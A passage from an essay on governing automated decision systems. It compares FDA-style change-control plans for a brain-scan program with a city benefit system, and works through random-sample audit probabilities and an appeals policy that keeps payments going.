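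Suppose a program detects bleeding in adults' brain scans. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it for a new brand of scanner, provided the manufacturer tests the new version on images kept separate from the training data. The plan would set the minimum share of bleeds that the new version must detect, the maximum share of false alarms, and what happens if the new version fails. If the manufacturer wanted to use the program on children, it would have to apply again, because that would change the program's intended use.

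These plans allow some iteration but limit it. They resemble the provision for planned changes in the EU's AI Act, but the FDA's guidance is clearer about what a good plan contains. A city could adapt that guidance for the benefit system's notes. Its plan might let the system remember which documents employers usually send but forbid notes about individual landlords.

The approach works less well for benefits than for scans because the city has a weaker standard to test against. Doctors can often establish later whether a patient was bleeding, but two competent officers may disagree about whether a tenant's explanation is credible. Manufacturers also have to anticipate useful changes, and regulators have to spend time on changes that may never happen. A plan covers only the changes a manufacturer makes. If hospitals start scanning a different group of patients, or doctors stop looking closely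 at scans that the program has cleared, performance can fall even if the software hasn't changed.

### Samples and appeals

When there are too many decisions to check in full, a few people can still audit a random sample carefully. If 2% of stopped payments are wrong, reinvestigating 50 of them has about a 64% chance of finding at least one error, and reinvestigating 150 has about a 95% chance. A random sample is much less likely to catch a rare fault. If a fault affects 5 of 1,000 decisions, a random sample of 50 will miss it about 77% of the time. The city could improve its chances by also checking extra cases from unusual groups, such as tenants with two employers.

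Auditors need the whole record of an inquiry, including the notes the system used, and should reach their own view before they see the system's conclusion. Even a perfect audit can help most tenants only indirectly, by leading the city to repair the system. A tenant outside the sample gets no benefit before her payment stops.

An appeal lets the person affected by a decision supply facts the system doesn't have. The tenant may be the only person who can explain that her employer paid her wages it owed. An appeal can also correct a mistake that officers and software share, provided the person who hears it doesn't start from the system's conclusion. Green points out that a right to human review puts the burden on people who have already been harmed. Many don't know about the right or lack the means to use it, and a remedy can come too late.

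The city can remove part of this burden by continuing payments until it decides the appeal. Suppose 20 tenants appeal, 10 are right, and each appeal takes two months. If the payments are £600 a month, the city risks up to £12,000 on the 10 who lose, though it may recover some of this. Without the payments, the 10 who win would each have been £1,200 short on their rent.
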